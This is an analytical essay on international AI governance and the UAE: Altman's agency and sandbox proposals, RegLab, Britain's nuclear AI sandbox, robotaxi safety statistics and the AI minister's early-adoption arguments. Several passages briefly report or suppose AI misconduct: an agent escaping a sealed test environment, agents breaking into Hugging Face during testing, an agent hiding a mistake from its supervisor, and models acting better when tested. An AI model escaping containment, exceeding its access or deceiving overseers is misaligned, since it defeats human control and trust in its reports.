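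Altman's interest in Emirati investment probably explains his compliments better than it explains his proposal. He had already proposed an agency to senators in Washington, from whom he was not raising money, and he has since repeated the idea in India. Calling for inspections was also not an obvious way to please Emirati investors. But he risked little by proposing an agency that would take years to create and would not cover the products he was selling.

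Altman's chip project could also have made the proposal harder to carry out. OpenAI wanted to track computing power, which is easiest while few companies make the chips. Trillions of dollars of new factories would have produced far more chips to track, perhaps from more suppliers.

### The promised conference

It is unclear whether the conference the minister promised ever took place. Reports of the session give no date, organiser or guest list for it. It cannot have been his roundtable on responsible AI, which took place the day before Altman spoke. Accounts of Altman's later appeals in India and at the UN do not mention a conference in the UAE, which is weak evidence that it never happened, or at least that it led to little.

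The UAE had some advantages as a host. It has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and Al Olama told TIME that the country could not compete with either in AI and did not want to. Vienna suited the IAEA partly because Austria was neutral in the Cold War. But the UAE's ties to China also worried American officials, Newman reported, and G42 had just promised to reduce its presence in China.

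The UAE's political system is a more serious objection. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people around the world should "democratically decide" the limits of AI systems, and the UAE gives its residents little say in political decisions. This matters less for a one-day meeting than for an agency's permanent home, because diplomats often negotiate in undemocratic countries and a treaty would still need approval elsewhere.

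One day would not have been enough to design an inspectorate, but leaders could have used it to name negotiators or ask engineers how to track chips. Either would have been more than the roundtables achieved. Al Olama also had to compete for leaders' time with the large AI summits that governments have since held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

### From an agency to shared limits

Altman repeated the comparison with the IAEA at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026), he wanted a global body that could coordinate oversight and respond quickly as risks changed. He also argued against concentrating control of AI in a few companies or governments, and said sharing control meant accepting that "some things are going to go wrong". An international agency would fit that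 view only if it limited the most powerful projects without running them.

By September 2026, others were making similar proposals. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory tests of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. In July, Al Olama had told a UN meeting that the world needed an independent judiciary to help institutions like the UN shape AI (The National, 2026).

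OpenAI's request had become more modest. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that the company asked the United States that month to lead a coalition on AI standards. Two days later, Altman told the Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. He asked for rapid incident reporting and for common tests that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. Such standards would be useful to an inspectorate but would not establish one.

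Washington may not accept even this. The day before Altman spoke, President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). ABC News also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI and a way to measure them. A week later Altman and Brockman took up the idea, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They wanted labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits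 could loosen as safety methods improved. The proposal resembles the yearly cap on AI progress that the two men suggested in 2023.

The measure is *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. A lower score is better. In general, for a text of N words to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N:

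*perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)*

Perplexity could provide a numerical threshold for AI, as the significant quantity does for plutonium. But unlike 8 kg of plutonium, which is the same amount in every country, a perplexity score depends on the text that the testers choose. No one knows which score marks the start of serious danger, and two models with the same score may differ greatly in what they can do if one has better tools or more time to work on a problem. Altman and Brockman's partial answer was to base the first threshold on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

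They also wrote, as an example of restraint, that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sealed test environment. They said the pause came at "a real competitive cost", which was why they wanted rules that bind every lab.

Constantin reported that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. In 2023 they had at least wanted an international authority with the power to inspect labs to do the checking.

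## The proposal to make the UAE a regulatory sandbox

Before Altman asked for an international agency in February 2024, he told Al Olama that, as minister for a day, he would create "more of a regulatory sandbox". He thought governments would find it very hard to get regulation right "in a vacuum", so he wanted a contained way to "give people the future and let them experiment with it". He would then see what went right and what went badly wrong, and write the rules based on that.

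According to ET Now, Al Olama replied that the UAE already had a platform that did this, the Regulations Lab, or RegLab. He admitted that it was not yet "truly global" and thought it should take on a specific use of AI. Altman agreed that this was worth doing.

Reporters expanded the idea as they retold it. Newman wrote that the UAE could serve as the world's sandbox and later lead the way on global rules. In the recording, Altman was describing one decision for one country, and he made his remark about global leadership when answering about the agency. Abdulla (2024), in *OpenAI CEO wants to organise AI summit in UAE*, described a place for AI developers to test limits, although Altman had talked about ordinary people trying the technology.

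Two days later Al Olama endorsed the bigger version, calling it an opportunity he personally wanted to see happen and "something we are going to push for", according to Bloomberg's *UAE Backs Sam Altman's Idea to Turn Itself Into AI Testing Ground*. He seems to have valued Altman's compliment at least as much as the experiment, saying that Altman's belief in the UAE as a "hub for pragmatic regulation" showed the country was a serious player in AI.

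### How a sandbox normally runs

Britain's financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, and more than 70 jurisdictions had one by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). Most were for finance. Suppose, for example, that a start-up has software that gives investment advice in a country where only a licensed person may do so.

1. **Application.** The company explains what is new, which rule stands in its way and what could go wrong.
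2. **Waiver.** The regulator suspends the rule about human advisers for this company only. The laws against fraud still apply.
3. **Limits.** The company may serve 500 customers for six months, and each may invest up to $5,000.
4. **Monitoring.** The company reports losses and complaints every month, and the regulator can stop the trial.
5. **Exit.** The regulator grants a full licence, grants a restricted one or tells the company to stop.
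6. **Rule change.** If the trial showed that the old rule was unnecessary, the regulator rewrites it for everyone.

The limits provide most of the protection. Even if the software loses every customer's money, the total loss is $2.5 million (500 × $5,000), and the regulator can require the company to set that sum aside in advance.

The last step separates a sandbox from an ordinary product trial, but it is easy to neglect. A sandbox directly helps only the companies in it, as *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out, and researchers have little evidence about how well sandboxes work. The European Union's draft rules for AI sandboxes are meant to spread the benefit. According to *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), the company and the regulator would write an exit report together, and other regulators could use it to interpret the law in later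 cases.

### The British nuclear sandbox

At a roundtable at the 2025 World Governments Summit, Mark Foy, the head of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), described how his agency had used a regulatory sandbox to work out how to regulate AI at nuclear sites. The sandbox's results had already been published. The UAE's nuclear regulator co-hosted the discussion, according to ONR's *Delving into regulation of nuclear industry AI at World Government Summit*.

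In this sandbox, ONR and Britain's Environment Agency held workshops about two AI systems that the nuclear industry might want to use. One would help find defects in a plant's structure, a job in which human inspectors succeed about 90% of the time. The other would control a robot that handles highly radioactive material inside a sealed glovebox. No AI system ran in a nuclear plant during the sandbox.

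A contractor, Adelard, first wrote a mock safety case for each system. A safety case is a structured argument that something is safe enough to use, with the evidence for each claim. Regulators, plant operators and AI specialists then looked for the weakest parts of each argument, chose four topics for each system and examined those in detail. They also rewrote the proposals where necessary, for example because they found the original robot project too simple to teach them much. The exercise took eight months.

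The participants concluded that nobody could yet put a number on the reliability of an AI component, as ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* explains. Where a failure could be serious, they recommended assuming that the AI will fail, which means setting its probability of failure to 1. In simplified form:

*chance of an accident = chance that the AI fails × chance that the protection then fails*

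If engineers believe each of these chances is one in 1,000, they would claim a risk of one in a million. If they have to set the first chance to 1, they can claim only one in 1,000, and any improvement must come from better protection. For the robot, the group suggested replacing the glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault.

Some of their other findings apply well beyond nuclear power:

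- Operators should introduce AI in phases, starting with advice to people and with tasks where mistakes matter little.
- When operators move a system to a new task, they should assume that its training data is no longer adequate.
- Developers should lock the algorithm and control any changes. A system that keeps learning would be very hard to justify for safety work.
- Testing alone may not show that a system is reliable.

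The regulators did not waive any rules, and ONR and the Environment Agency stressed that the findings were not formal positions. A paper exercise can't reveal a fault that no participant has imagined. But it cost little and endangered no one, and before a company applied to use the technology, regulators learned what evidence to ask for.

ONR published the results in *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) and has since repeated the exercise with a seven-month project on AI that interprets images and video, which involved more than 20 people from ten organisations, according to ONR (2026). The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, now runs an international version. In April 2026 it reported on its first round, which covered real-time monitoring of nuclear plants, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). Little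 of this can be credited to the summit, because ONR was already working with its American and Canadian counterparts when Foy spoke in Dubai.

### Testing a society instead of a product

Altman's proposal was much more ambitious than the investment sandbox above, which tests one product on 500 people who chose to join. He wanted to find out what happens when people live with AI that most of the world does not have yet. Such a test suits his fear of "very subtle societal misalignments" better than the international agency he proposed.

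A nationwide launch would also make it very hard to learn anything reliable. If every school in the country adopts AI tutors and exam results improve, the tutors may be responsible, or the exams may have become easier. Researchers would need a comparison, which the UAE could provide by introducing the tutors in three emirates a year before the other four.

The results might not apply elsewhere either. Many of the UAE's expatriates need a job to keep their visas. If AI put a million of them out of work, many would leave, and the unemployment rate might hardly move. The ruling family's power to make society-wide changes makes the experiment easier to run, but Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) observed that such changes "couldn't be replicated in a democracy".

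Consent is another problem. A customer can leave a trial of investment software, but a resident can't easily avoid AI that the immigration office uses. A sandbox also depends on people complaining when something goes wrong. The UAE punishes some kinds of public criticism, so a low number of complaints would not show that few people had been harmed.

### What RegLab may license

RegLab's legal basis, the UAE government's *Federal Decree Law of 2018 on the Projects of Future Nature* (2018), is much older than Altman's suggestion. The September 2018 decree has three articles. It lets the cabinet grant an interim licence to an innovative project that uses AI or other new technology, provided that no existing law regulates the project and the purpose is to prepare such a law. The cabinet may also temporarily exempt the project from any federal legislation, as far as the project requires.

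The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (14) of 2019* requires an applicant to show that the project is feasible, study its effects, identify its risks and explain how to manage them. RegLab collects the views of the government bodies concerned and sends the Cabinet a recommendation, which names the laws to waive and any financial guarantees. The company must obey every other law, and it alone is liable for harm to third parties. RegLab sets the length of the trial and checks that the company still meets the conditions.

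This framework is serious and in some ways strict, but it has two gaps that matter for Altman's idea. The resolution sets no maximum length for a trial, and although RegLab must keep records of applications, it does not have to publish what a trial found. A sandbox for the whole world would need to share its results. The exemptions also cover only federal law, so a company may still need permission from Dubai or Abu Dhabi.

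RegLab belongs to the cabinet's general secretariat, and Al Olama does not run it. Since 2024 a ten-member committee has overseen it. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, chairs the committee, and the executive director of Al Olama's office is a member, according to UAE Legislation's *The UAE Regulations Lab Committee Discusses Various Aspects of Legislation* (2024). Al Olama's promise to push for an AI sandbox was therefore partly a promise to persuade his colleagues.

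Only a few projects are known. The UAE government's *Regulatory sandboxes in the UAE* lists self-driving vehicles, electric cargo aircraft, fractional bonds (which let people buy a small share of a bond), and a health data repository with a disease registry. AI drives the vehicles, and the health project includes studies that use it. None of the projects tests a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT. The UAE has separate sandboxes for telecommunications, insurance, and the financial free zones of Dubai and Abu Dhabi. The telecommunications regulator launched its sandbox on the sidelines of the 2023 summit.

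### A million kilometres of driverless taxis

RegLab's best-documented AI trial involves WeRide, a Chinese company that makes self-driving taxis. The cabinet approved WeRide's national licence on 3 July 2023, as Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet approves testing of self-driving vehicles on its roads* (2023) reported, and RegLab was to handle the testing. WeRide had already been operating the cars in Abu Dhabi since 2021.

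WeRide began tests without a safety operator on board in the second quarter of 2025. On 31 October it received a permit to carry paying passengers without an operator, and by then its taxis had covered nearly a million kilometres in Abu Dhabi, according to WeRide (2025). SceneNow's *WeRide Secures UAE Approval for Fully Driverless Robotaxi Operations* attributes the permit to RegLab. Bracewell (2026), a law firm's review, attributes it to Abu Dhabi's transport authority, working with RegLab. The authority monitors the cars in real time and logs incidents and violations.

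The trial also led slowly towards new rules. In September 2024 the UAE passed its first federal traffic law to cover self-driving vehicles, but left their inspection, licensing and testing to later cabinet decisions. The law took effect in March 2025 and its executive regulations were due within six months, but Bracewell was still waiting for them in August 2026. Driverless taxis were therefore in commercial service before the country had finished the federal rules for them. The trial's influence on the law is also hard to judge, because Dubai had already passed its own law on autonomous vehicles in 2023.

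A million kilometres sounds like a lot, but it says little about rare accidents. If the true rate of fatal crashes is *p* per kilometre, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is about *e*^(−*pn*). Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. This leads to a simple rule:

*highest rate that the record cannot rule out ≈ 3 / n*

If WeRide's cars killed nobody in their first million kilometres, their true rate could still be as high as three fatal crashes per million kilometres. The United States has roughly eight road deaths per billion kilometres, so the cars could be about 375 times as deadly as American traffic. WeRide would have to drive about 375 million kilometres without a death to rule out a rate worse than the American one.

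Regulators can partly get around this problem by counting sudden braking, minor collisions and moments when a car fails to interpret its surroundings correctly, all of which happen much more often than deaths. This works for cars because engineers understand fairly well how a small driving error can become a fatal one.

### Why catastrophes are different

The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for catastrophic risk. If 100 advanced AI systems ran for a year without a disaster, the record would rule out only an annual risk above about 3% for each system. A 3% yearly chance of a catastrophe would be intolerable, and nobody could responsibly wait for a disaster to measure the chance more exactly.

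Sandboxes work best when people can detect harm during the trial, contain it and repair it afterwards. If a frontier model helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm would spread far beyond the participants, and no guarantee could cover it.

A careless or malicious user would be unlikely to take part in a sandbox trial. RegLab's applicants must explain their plans, prove their expertise and sign a promise to follow the conditions. A trial with careful users gives little information about what a careless or malicious one would do with the same model.

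Loss of control might happen too early for a sandbox to catch it. RegLab licenses projects when someone wants to try them in the UAE, but an AI developer can lose control of a model while still training or testing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 during an internal test, so a sandbox in Dubai would not have been involved.

The nuclear findings also raise this difficulty. If engineers must assume that an AI component will fail, they need a container whose strength they know. They can calculate the force of a robot's arm and build a stronger box, but nobody can make such a calculation for a capable system with internet access, because it might find a weakness in the surrounding software that the developers missed.

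The slow, subtle harms Altman described are a middle case. A society-wide trial might reveal that people were relying too heavily on AI, but perhaps only after ministries had dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work without it. The government could then formally end the trial and still be unable to return to working without AI.

### What a sandbox could still teach

One good reply from supporters of sandboxes is that small failures often come before large ones. An AI agent in a permits office might hide a mistake from its supervisor, and officials who noticed would learn about the problem before anyone gave a similar agent control of a power station. Such warnings are valuable when a danger grows gradually, but less reliable if a new ability appears suddenly or a model behaves better when it detects a test.

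Another reply is that regulators learn by doing. The EU lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the aims of its AI sandboxes, and each member state must have at least one by 2 August 2027, a year later than planned, according to *MARLA* (2026). The UAE's law dates from 2018, well ahead of Europe's sandboxes. But the EU's AI Act also requires companies to monitor certain systems after they go on sale and report serious incidents. Those duties apply whether or not a company volunteers for a sandbox, so they can reveal problems that a small trial would miss.

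The British nuclear approach seems more promising for frontier AI than Altman's. A lab could submit a safety case for an unreleased model. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot escape its test environment, or that its safeguards will stop people from using it to make a weapon. Regulators and independent researchers would then spend several months trying to refute the argument. The public would face no extra risk, and officials would learn which claims the lab could support.

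The UAE could host this without having a leading lab of its own. The labs would have to share some secrets and might refuse, and a weak panel could wrongly approve a dangerous model. Still, this would give Al Olama a specific use case for AI, which he told Altman that RegLab needed.

### Are companies looking for light rules?

Critics suspect that governments use sandboxes to attract companies that want to avoid regulation. RegLab's own marketing lends this some support. The Dubai Future Foundation's *UAE Regulations Lab* says the lab was created to "spark new markets" by "fast-tracking the adoption of emerging technology". It offers multinationals a welcoming place to run tests and start-ups government backing. The foundation's chief executive is also deputy chairman of the committee that oversees RegLab, so the same person helps both promote and supervise the trials.

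The problem also arises outside the UAE. A regulator that runs a sandbox has to encourage new products and protect people from them, and *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* describes an "undeniable tension" between the two in finance. It also suggests that venture capitalists welcome the lower regulatory risk. A company might therefore join a sandbox mainly to impress investors.

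The Dubai Future Foundation has a reasonable case for acting early. According to its *Emerging technology regulation request*, regulating too soon can stifle an invention, while waiting too long may let people get hurt. The charge also looks too simple, because the legal texts keep companies liable for the harm they cause, and WeRide tested its taxis without a safety operator for months before it received a permit to carry paying passengers that way.

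The charge also applies poorly to frontier AI, because a sandbox can only relax rules that exist. The UAE has no dedicated AI law in force, according to *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates*, a guide by the law firm CMS. An AI lab that wants light regulation in the UAE can have it without applying to RegLab, so a sandbox that imposed conditions on frontier models would probably make the UAE's regulation stricter.

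### What OpenAI did in the UAE instead

OpenAI's business in the UAE grew quickly after Altman's interview, but mostly through infrastructure and products. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, its May 2025 announcement of a data centre project, the company said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". This sounds a little like giving people the future, but OpenAI described the purpose as innovation and economic growth, and did not mention a plan to measure the effects on society or to write rules from them.

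It was unclear what "nationwide" meant. The two sides had discussed giving every resident free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, but had not reached a final deal by August 2025, according to The National (2025). The UAE was also the first pilot of OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build AI capacity. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, explained the programme by saying that "infrastructure is destiny", Fortune (2025) reported.

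In early 2026 OpenAI was in talks with G42 about a special version of ChatGPT for the UAE. OpenAI would further train its existing model instead of building a new one, according to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. Semafor compared this to American technology companies censoring content to operate in some countries. Altman had proposed using experience with the product to decide what the rules should be, and such a project would reverse that by changing the product to fit the country's rules.

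The nearest thing to a sandbox came on 2 November 2026, when Altman visited Abu Dhabi and OpenAI signed agreements there on government, investment and energy. Under the government agreement, the emirate is converting some of its regulations into a form AI can read, and OpenAI's models check permit and certificate applications against them. The system is already in use for food imports, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision.

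This project might improve some regulations, because translating a rule for a machine often exposes vague wording or contradictions. But the project applies food rules rather than testing new rules for AI. None of the agreements that OpenAI and its Emirati partners have announced sets up a trial of AI rules.

The permit system could still become a useful experiment. Abu Dhabi hopes to cut processing times from days to minutes (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). An official with only a few minutes for each file may simply approve whatever the AI recommends, and the British nuclear group warned that people tend to trust technology too much. Abu Dhabi could slip some deliberately faulty applications into the queue and publish how many the AI missed, how many the officials caught, and the error rate at which it would stop the experiment.

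## The minister's argument for putting opportunity first

Al Olama has argued for years in interviews and speeches that governments should adopt AI early. In October 2017, hours after taking office, he told a panel in Abu Dhabi that existing AI was "very narrow" and that threats to mankind were "still a long time away", as The National reported. He preferred to talk about climate change, where AI might offer a "quick win". In an interview with Entrepreneur in early 2018, he called AI an opportunity for the UAE rather than a challenge. In September 2019, he told Al-Monitor that the country did not need to "wait and be followers".

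After ChatGPT appeared, he began to describe himself as neutral. He said in September 2023 that he viewed AI neither positively nor negatively, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Omar Sultan Al Olama urges media to harness the potential*. Two months later, a panel asked him to rate his optimism from one to ten. He chose five and said people should worry about any official who chose another number, according to Fortune's *Insight from the UAE's minister for A.I* (2023).

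The minister's advice favoured adopting AI early. On 16 January 2024 he told an audience in Davos that a country that embraces AI will be "complete", one that is late will be "finished", and one that rejects it will be "completely finished", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In April 2025 he said that most conversations about AI were about innovation and regulation, but that the UAE had adopted a third idea, acceleration, as its "ethos", according to Entrepreneur's *ICYMI*. Arabian Reseller quoted him as adding that "we should not compromise regulation for the sake of innovation". *Minister cautions against over-regulating AI industry* (Abbas, 2025) reported that he described himself the same week as "pro-regulation in ways that are necessary" but warned against too much of it.

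He does not seem to have set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from these statements and others, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Countries that are late to adopt a general technology, one that nearly every industry can use, fall behind and struggle to catch up.
2. Governments that fear a technology, or do not understand it, ban it or write bad rules for it.
3. AI is many different technologies, so no single set of rules can suit all of it.
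4. Governments should therefore adopt AI early, train their officials and regulate particular uses.

The conclusion also depends on a premise he seldom states, that a government that adopts AI early can correct its mistakes later. This is usually true of software that manages traffic lights.

### The sultan and the printing press

Al Olama's favourite evidence for the first two premises is a story about the Ottoman Empire. He was already telling a short version in *Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence*, an Oxford Business Group interview for a 2020 report on Abu Dhabi. He said every civilisation welcomed the printing press except the Arab world, "where it was banned for 200 years".

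He made the argument in full at a business conference in Abu Dhabi on 28 November 2023. He said the Middle East had once been centuries ahead of everyone else and fell behind because it "overregulated" the printing press. In his account, calligraphers told the sultan they would lose their jobs, and religious scholars warned that people would print false copies of the Quran. The sultan's advisers did not know what the machine would do, so they proposed to ban it, watch what happened to other societies and then reconsider. Hetzner, in *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (2023), named the sultan as Selim I and dated the decision to 1515.

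The story suits his purpose very well. Its three groups stand for job loss, misinformation and fear of the unknown, which are common worries about AI. As an Arab minister, he is also criticising his own region's past rather than lecturing others about theirs.

The Ottoman ban on printing may never have happened. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz traced the claim that two sultans banned printing, and called it a rumour. It began among early modern Europeans, who wanted to explain why Ottomans did not print, and a ban fit their view that the empire was inadequate. Ottoman writers picked up the claim in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians made it respectable. She concludes that the surviving sources do not support it (abstract reposted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023).

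İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*, a chapter in a history of the city, also calls the supposed bans of 1485 and 1515 "unfounded". Jewish refugees from Spain printed a law book in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians opened a press there in 1567. Sultan Murad III issued an edict allowing merchants to sell an Arabic geometry book printed in Rome.

The minister's dates don't fit well either. He said the ban lasted 189 years, "to be specific", but the first Turkish press in Istanbul opened in 1727, 212 years after 1515 and 242 years after 1485.

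Parts of his story are accurate. Jews were printing in Istanbul 234 years before Muslims had a press there for books in Turkish. When İbrahim Müteferrika opened that press, the empire's chief religious authority ruled that it could not print works on Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet or interpretation of the Quran, according to Başaran's *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (2023). Fear of what people might print was probably one reason for this restriction. İstanbul Tarihi accepts that many scribes opposed printing because it threatened their income, and mentions an unverifiable report that an attempt to start a press in the seventeenth century failed for this reason. Some economists still think that Ottoman restrictions were wider and lasted longer than those in Europe.

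But the people Al Olama portrays as enemies of the press also helped run it. Başaran found that religious scholars chose, corrected and edited books for the state press, and that calligraphers designed its letters. The ruling that kept religious works off Müteferrika's press also appointed three judges to check its books for mistakes.

Weak demand seems to explain much of the delay. Müteferrika printed 12,500 copies of his books between 1729 and 1742, but two judges who took over after his death printed only one more title before poor sales closed the press. A later owner lost money and would print again only if the state covered his costs. Few people could read Turkish, scribes could supply the books students needed, and readers who loved fine handwriting found early Arabic type ugly. Printing in Turkish and Arabic began in earnest only in the nineteenth century, according to Ayalon's *The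 Arabic Print Revolution*.

The ban's supposed date of 1515 also makes it harder to support the claim that it caused the decline, because the empire kept expanding afterward. Selim conquered Syria and Egypt within two years, and his son's army reached Vienna in 1529. A shortage of printed books may still have held the empire back over several centuries, but many other things may have too.

If demand mattered more than a ban, the lesson for AI would be that not restricting a technology isn't enough to spread it. A government would also need useful products, people who can use them and prices they can afford. That would support Al Olama's training courses more than it would support his warnings about regulation.

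One example could not prove the first premise anyway, because late adopters were lucky to miss some technologies. In the early 1960s an American drug official, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Under the minister's rule, this would have made the United States a late adopter. But the drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, and her delay spared most American families.

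### Are the fearful ignorant?

Al Olama told the Davos audience that governments tend to react to AI by thinking, "we don't understand it, let's put a tape around it and let's ban it". According to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*, he complained in another Davos discussion that week that "certain players" were approaching AI with ignorance, and he wanted officials to educate themselves before regulating it.

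The UAE has put some effort into educating officials and the public. By late 2023, more than 400 officials at director level or above had taken an eight-month course with the University of Oxford. Each year on 29 October, the government sends everyone in the country a text message with a link to a coding exercise. Al Olama said that over 180,000 people had completed it, which is under 2% of the population. Schools teach coding from grade five and AI, including its ethics, from grade nine.

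These numbers count the people who attended but don't measure whether they now make better decisions. In October 2024 the minister said that if decision-makers are aware of what is happening, "they'll be able to take the right decisions" (Alomar, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*, 2024). Awareness helps, but an official may understand a system perfectly and still approve it because a superior wants it in use by the end of the month. An example of a graduate who had turned down an AI system, with the reason, would be better evidence for the course.

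He also argued in April 2024 that most governments that banned a technology out of ignorance had later backtracked, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank that hosted him. But a government can also reverse a ban because the ban worked. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and let it return about four weeks later, after OpenAI had agreed to explain how it used people's data, to let them object and to check users' ages.

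The premise fits catastrophic risk worst. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. They included Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible. Some of them may be wrong, and executives have commercial reasons for what they sign, but they all already understand what AI is.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

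"AI is not one technology," Al Olama told TIME in September 2023. He said the risks also depend on the country. Driverless vehicles would do the UAE more good than harm because its roads are new, he argued, but they could be very disruptive in a country with a million truck drivers. He also said a country about to hold an election has more reason to worry about fake news. That November he told Al-Monitor (2023) that trying to regulate everything "that has the word AI in it" was a non-starter.

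He is right about that, but hardly anyone proposes it. The serious disagreement is about general-purpose models. Suppose 1,000 hospitals, banks and schools build services on the same frontier model, and the model has a hidden fault. If governments regulate only uses, each regulator has to deal with the fault separately, knowing much less about the model than its developer does. With a rule for the developer, the fault could be caught once, before release.

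Rules for models are not enough either, because a model that is safe for suggesting recipes may be dangerous in an operating theatre. The European Union's AI Act therefore regulates both models and their uses. It sorts uses by risk and puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them.

Arvind Krishna of IBM, who sat on the same panel at Davos, gave the clearest statement of the opposite view. He wanted governments to "regulate the use cases", with stricter rules for riskier ones, because he thought regulating the technology itself would stop innovation. But he also wanted the law to hold developers responsible if they misused data or let others apply their models badly.

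When Al Olama questioned Huang in Dubai a month later, he argued that governments regulate uses of electricity and not electricity itself. He had used the same comparison more accurately in the Fortune interview, to explain why a country needs an AI minister. Governments appointed energy ministers, he said, to make sure that electricity was "being produced in the right manner" as well as distributed properly. Governments do regulate how electricity is produced. A nuclear power station needs a licence before it can supply electricity, because an accident there would harm people who never used any, and a frontier lab is more like the power station than an appliance that uses its electricity.

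### When delay and error have unequal costs

He has also said a lot about catastrophe, mostly between May 2023 and October 2024. In May 2023 he asked for oversight of AI as rigorous as the world's monitoring of weapons-grade uranium, and told The National that countries could not wait for company leaders to work out a plan with American lawmakers. In September he told TIME that he had first thought the UAE could govern AI alone, but was now "100% certain" that no country could.

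On 11 October 2023 the minister said his biggest fear was that governments would take too long to regulate AI, and that 20 years would be too late. He gave military drones as an example of what could go badly wrong. In the same talk he said, "You can't govern AI. It is impossible" (Cabral, *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*, 2023), meaning that nobody can govern it as a single technology. Listeners might still have wondered how the world was supposed to monitor AI as it does uranium.

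That November he compared AI to climate change. Both cross borders, both get harder to deal with the longer governments wait, and both have too few experts. At Davos he said in one answer that the chance of AI taking over the world was "very low today" and that it was "only a matter of time before we have a catastrophe". These can both be true if he meant different disasters, such as a cyberattack for the second, but the moderator moved on.

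His fullest statement is *I Was the First AI Minister in History* (2024), an article he wrote for TIME that week. He called the potential for harm "colossal" and listed rogue AI that paralyses infrastructure, deepfakes that destroy trust in information, and cyberattacks that kill many people. He wrote that governments had improved nuclear safety after Chernobyl and had improved the language of air traffic control after two jumbo jets collided in Tenerife in 1977. With AI, he argued, governments "cannot afford to wait" for a disaster.

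This is a strong argument, but it conflicts with his usual method. In the Oxford Business Group interview, he had said that the UAE tries a technology in a sandbox for six months, then decides whether to adopt it or "return to the drawing board". This method relies on learning from experience, which the article says will come too late in a catastrophe.

A simple sum shows why the difference matters. Suppose a government can wait a year for better safety tests. Waiting costs *B* in lost benefits, a catastrophe would cost *L*, and the better tests would lower the chance of one by *r*. Waiting is worthwhile if:

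*r × L > B*

If a year's delay costs 1% of a year's national income, and a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of income, then waiting is worthwhile as long as *r* is above 0.01 / 50, or one in 5,000. For a visa chatbot, the loss *L* is only that a few travellers get angry, so waiting makes no sense.

Supporters of early adoption can fairly reply that nobody knows *r*, and that a large enough *L* could justify stopping almost anything. They can also argue that delay might increase the danger if a careless rival goes ahead, or if it also holds back better defences. Al Olama made a version of the last point when he said that governments would need AI to govern AI.

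The minister has only hinted at his best reply, which is that a small country using AI in its permit offices hardly changes the chance that a lab in California or Hangzhou loses control of a model. For the UAE as a user, *r* is close to zero, and adopting early may well be right. This is consistent with his calls for coordination abroad, which are mostly about building AI. But the UAE also develops its own Falcon models and is building one of the world's largest AI data centres. The reply does not apply to either project, and "adopt early" is poor advice for the people deciding what to train there.

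The remedy in his TIME article was much weaker than the diagnosis. He wanted countries to agree on a few simple laws, like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. He imagined an AI that could treat only one of two dying patients, and thought this law would make it leave the choice to a human. But the law would not do this, because it forbids letting either patient die, which the machine could not avoid, and does not require the machine to consult a human. A more basic problem is that developers do not know how to make a model reliably obey even a simple law. The article also does not propose inspectors, audits or a threshold for dangerous models, although he had asked for something like them eight months earlier.

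He wanted alarms about AI to serve as "malleable guardrails that guide rather than hinder" its development. Flexible limits are fine for most products, but preventing the disasters he had just listed would sometimes require stopping something.

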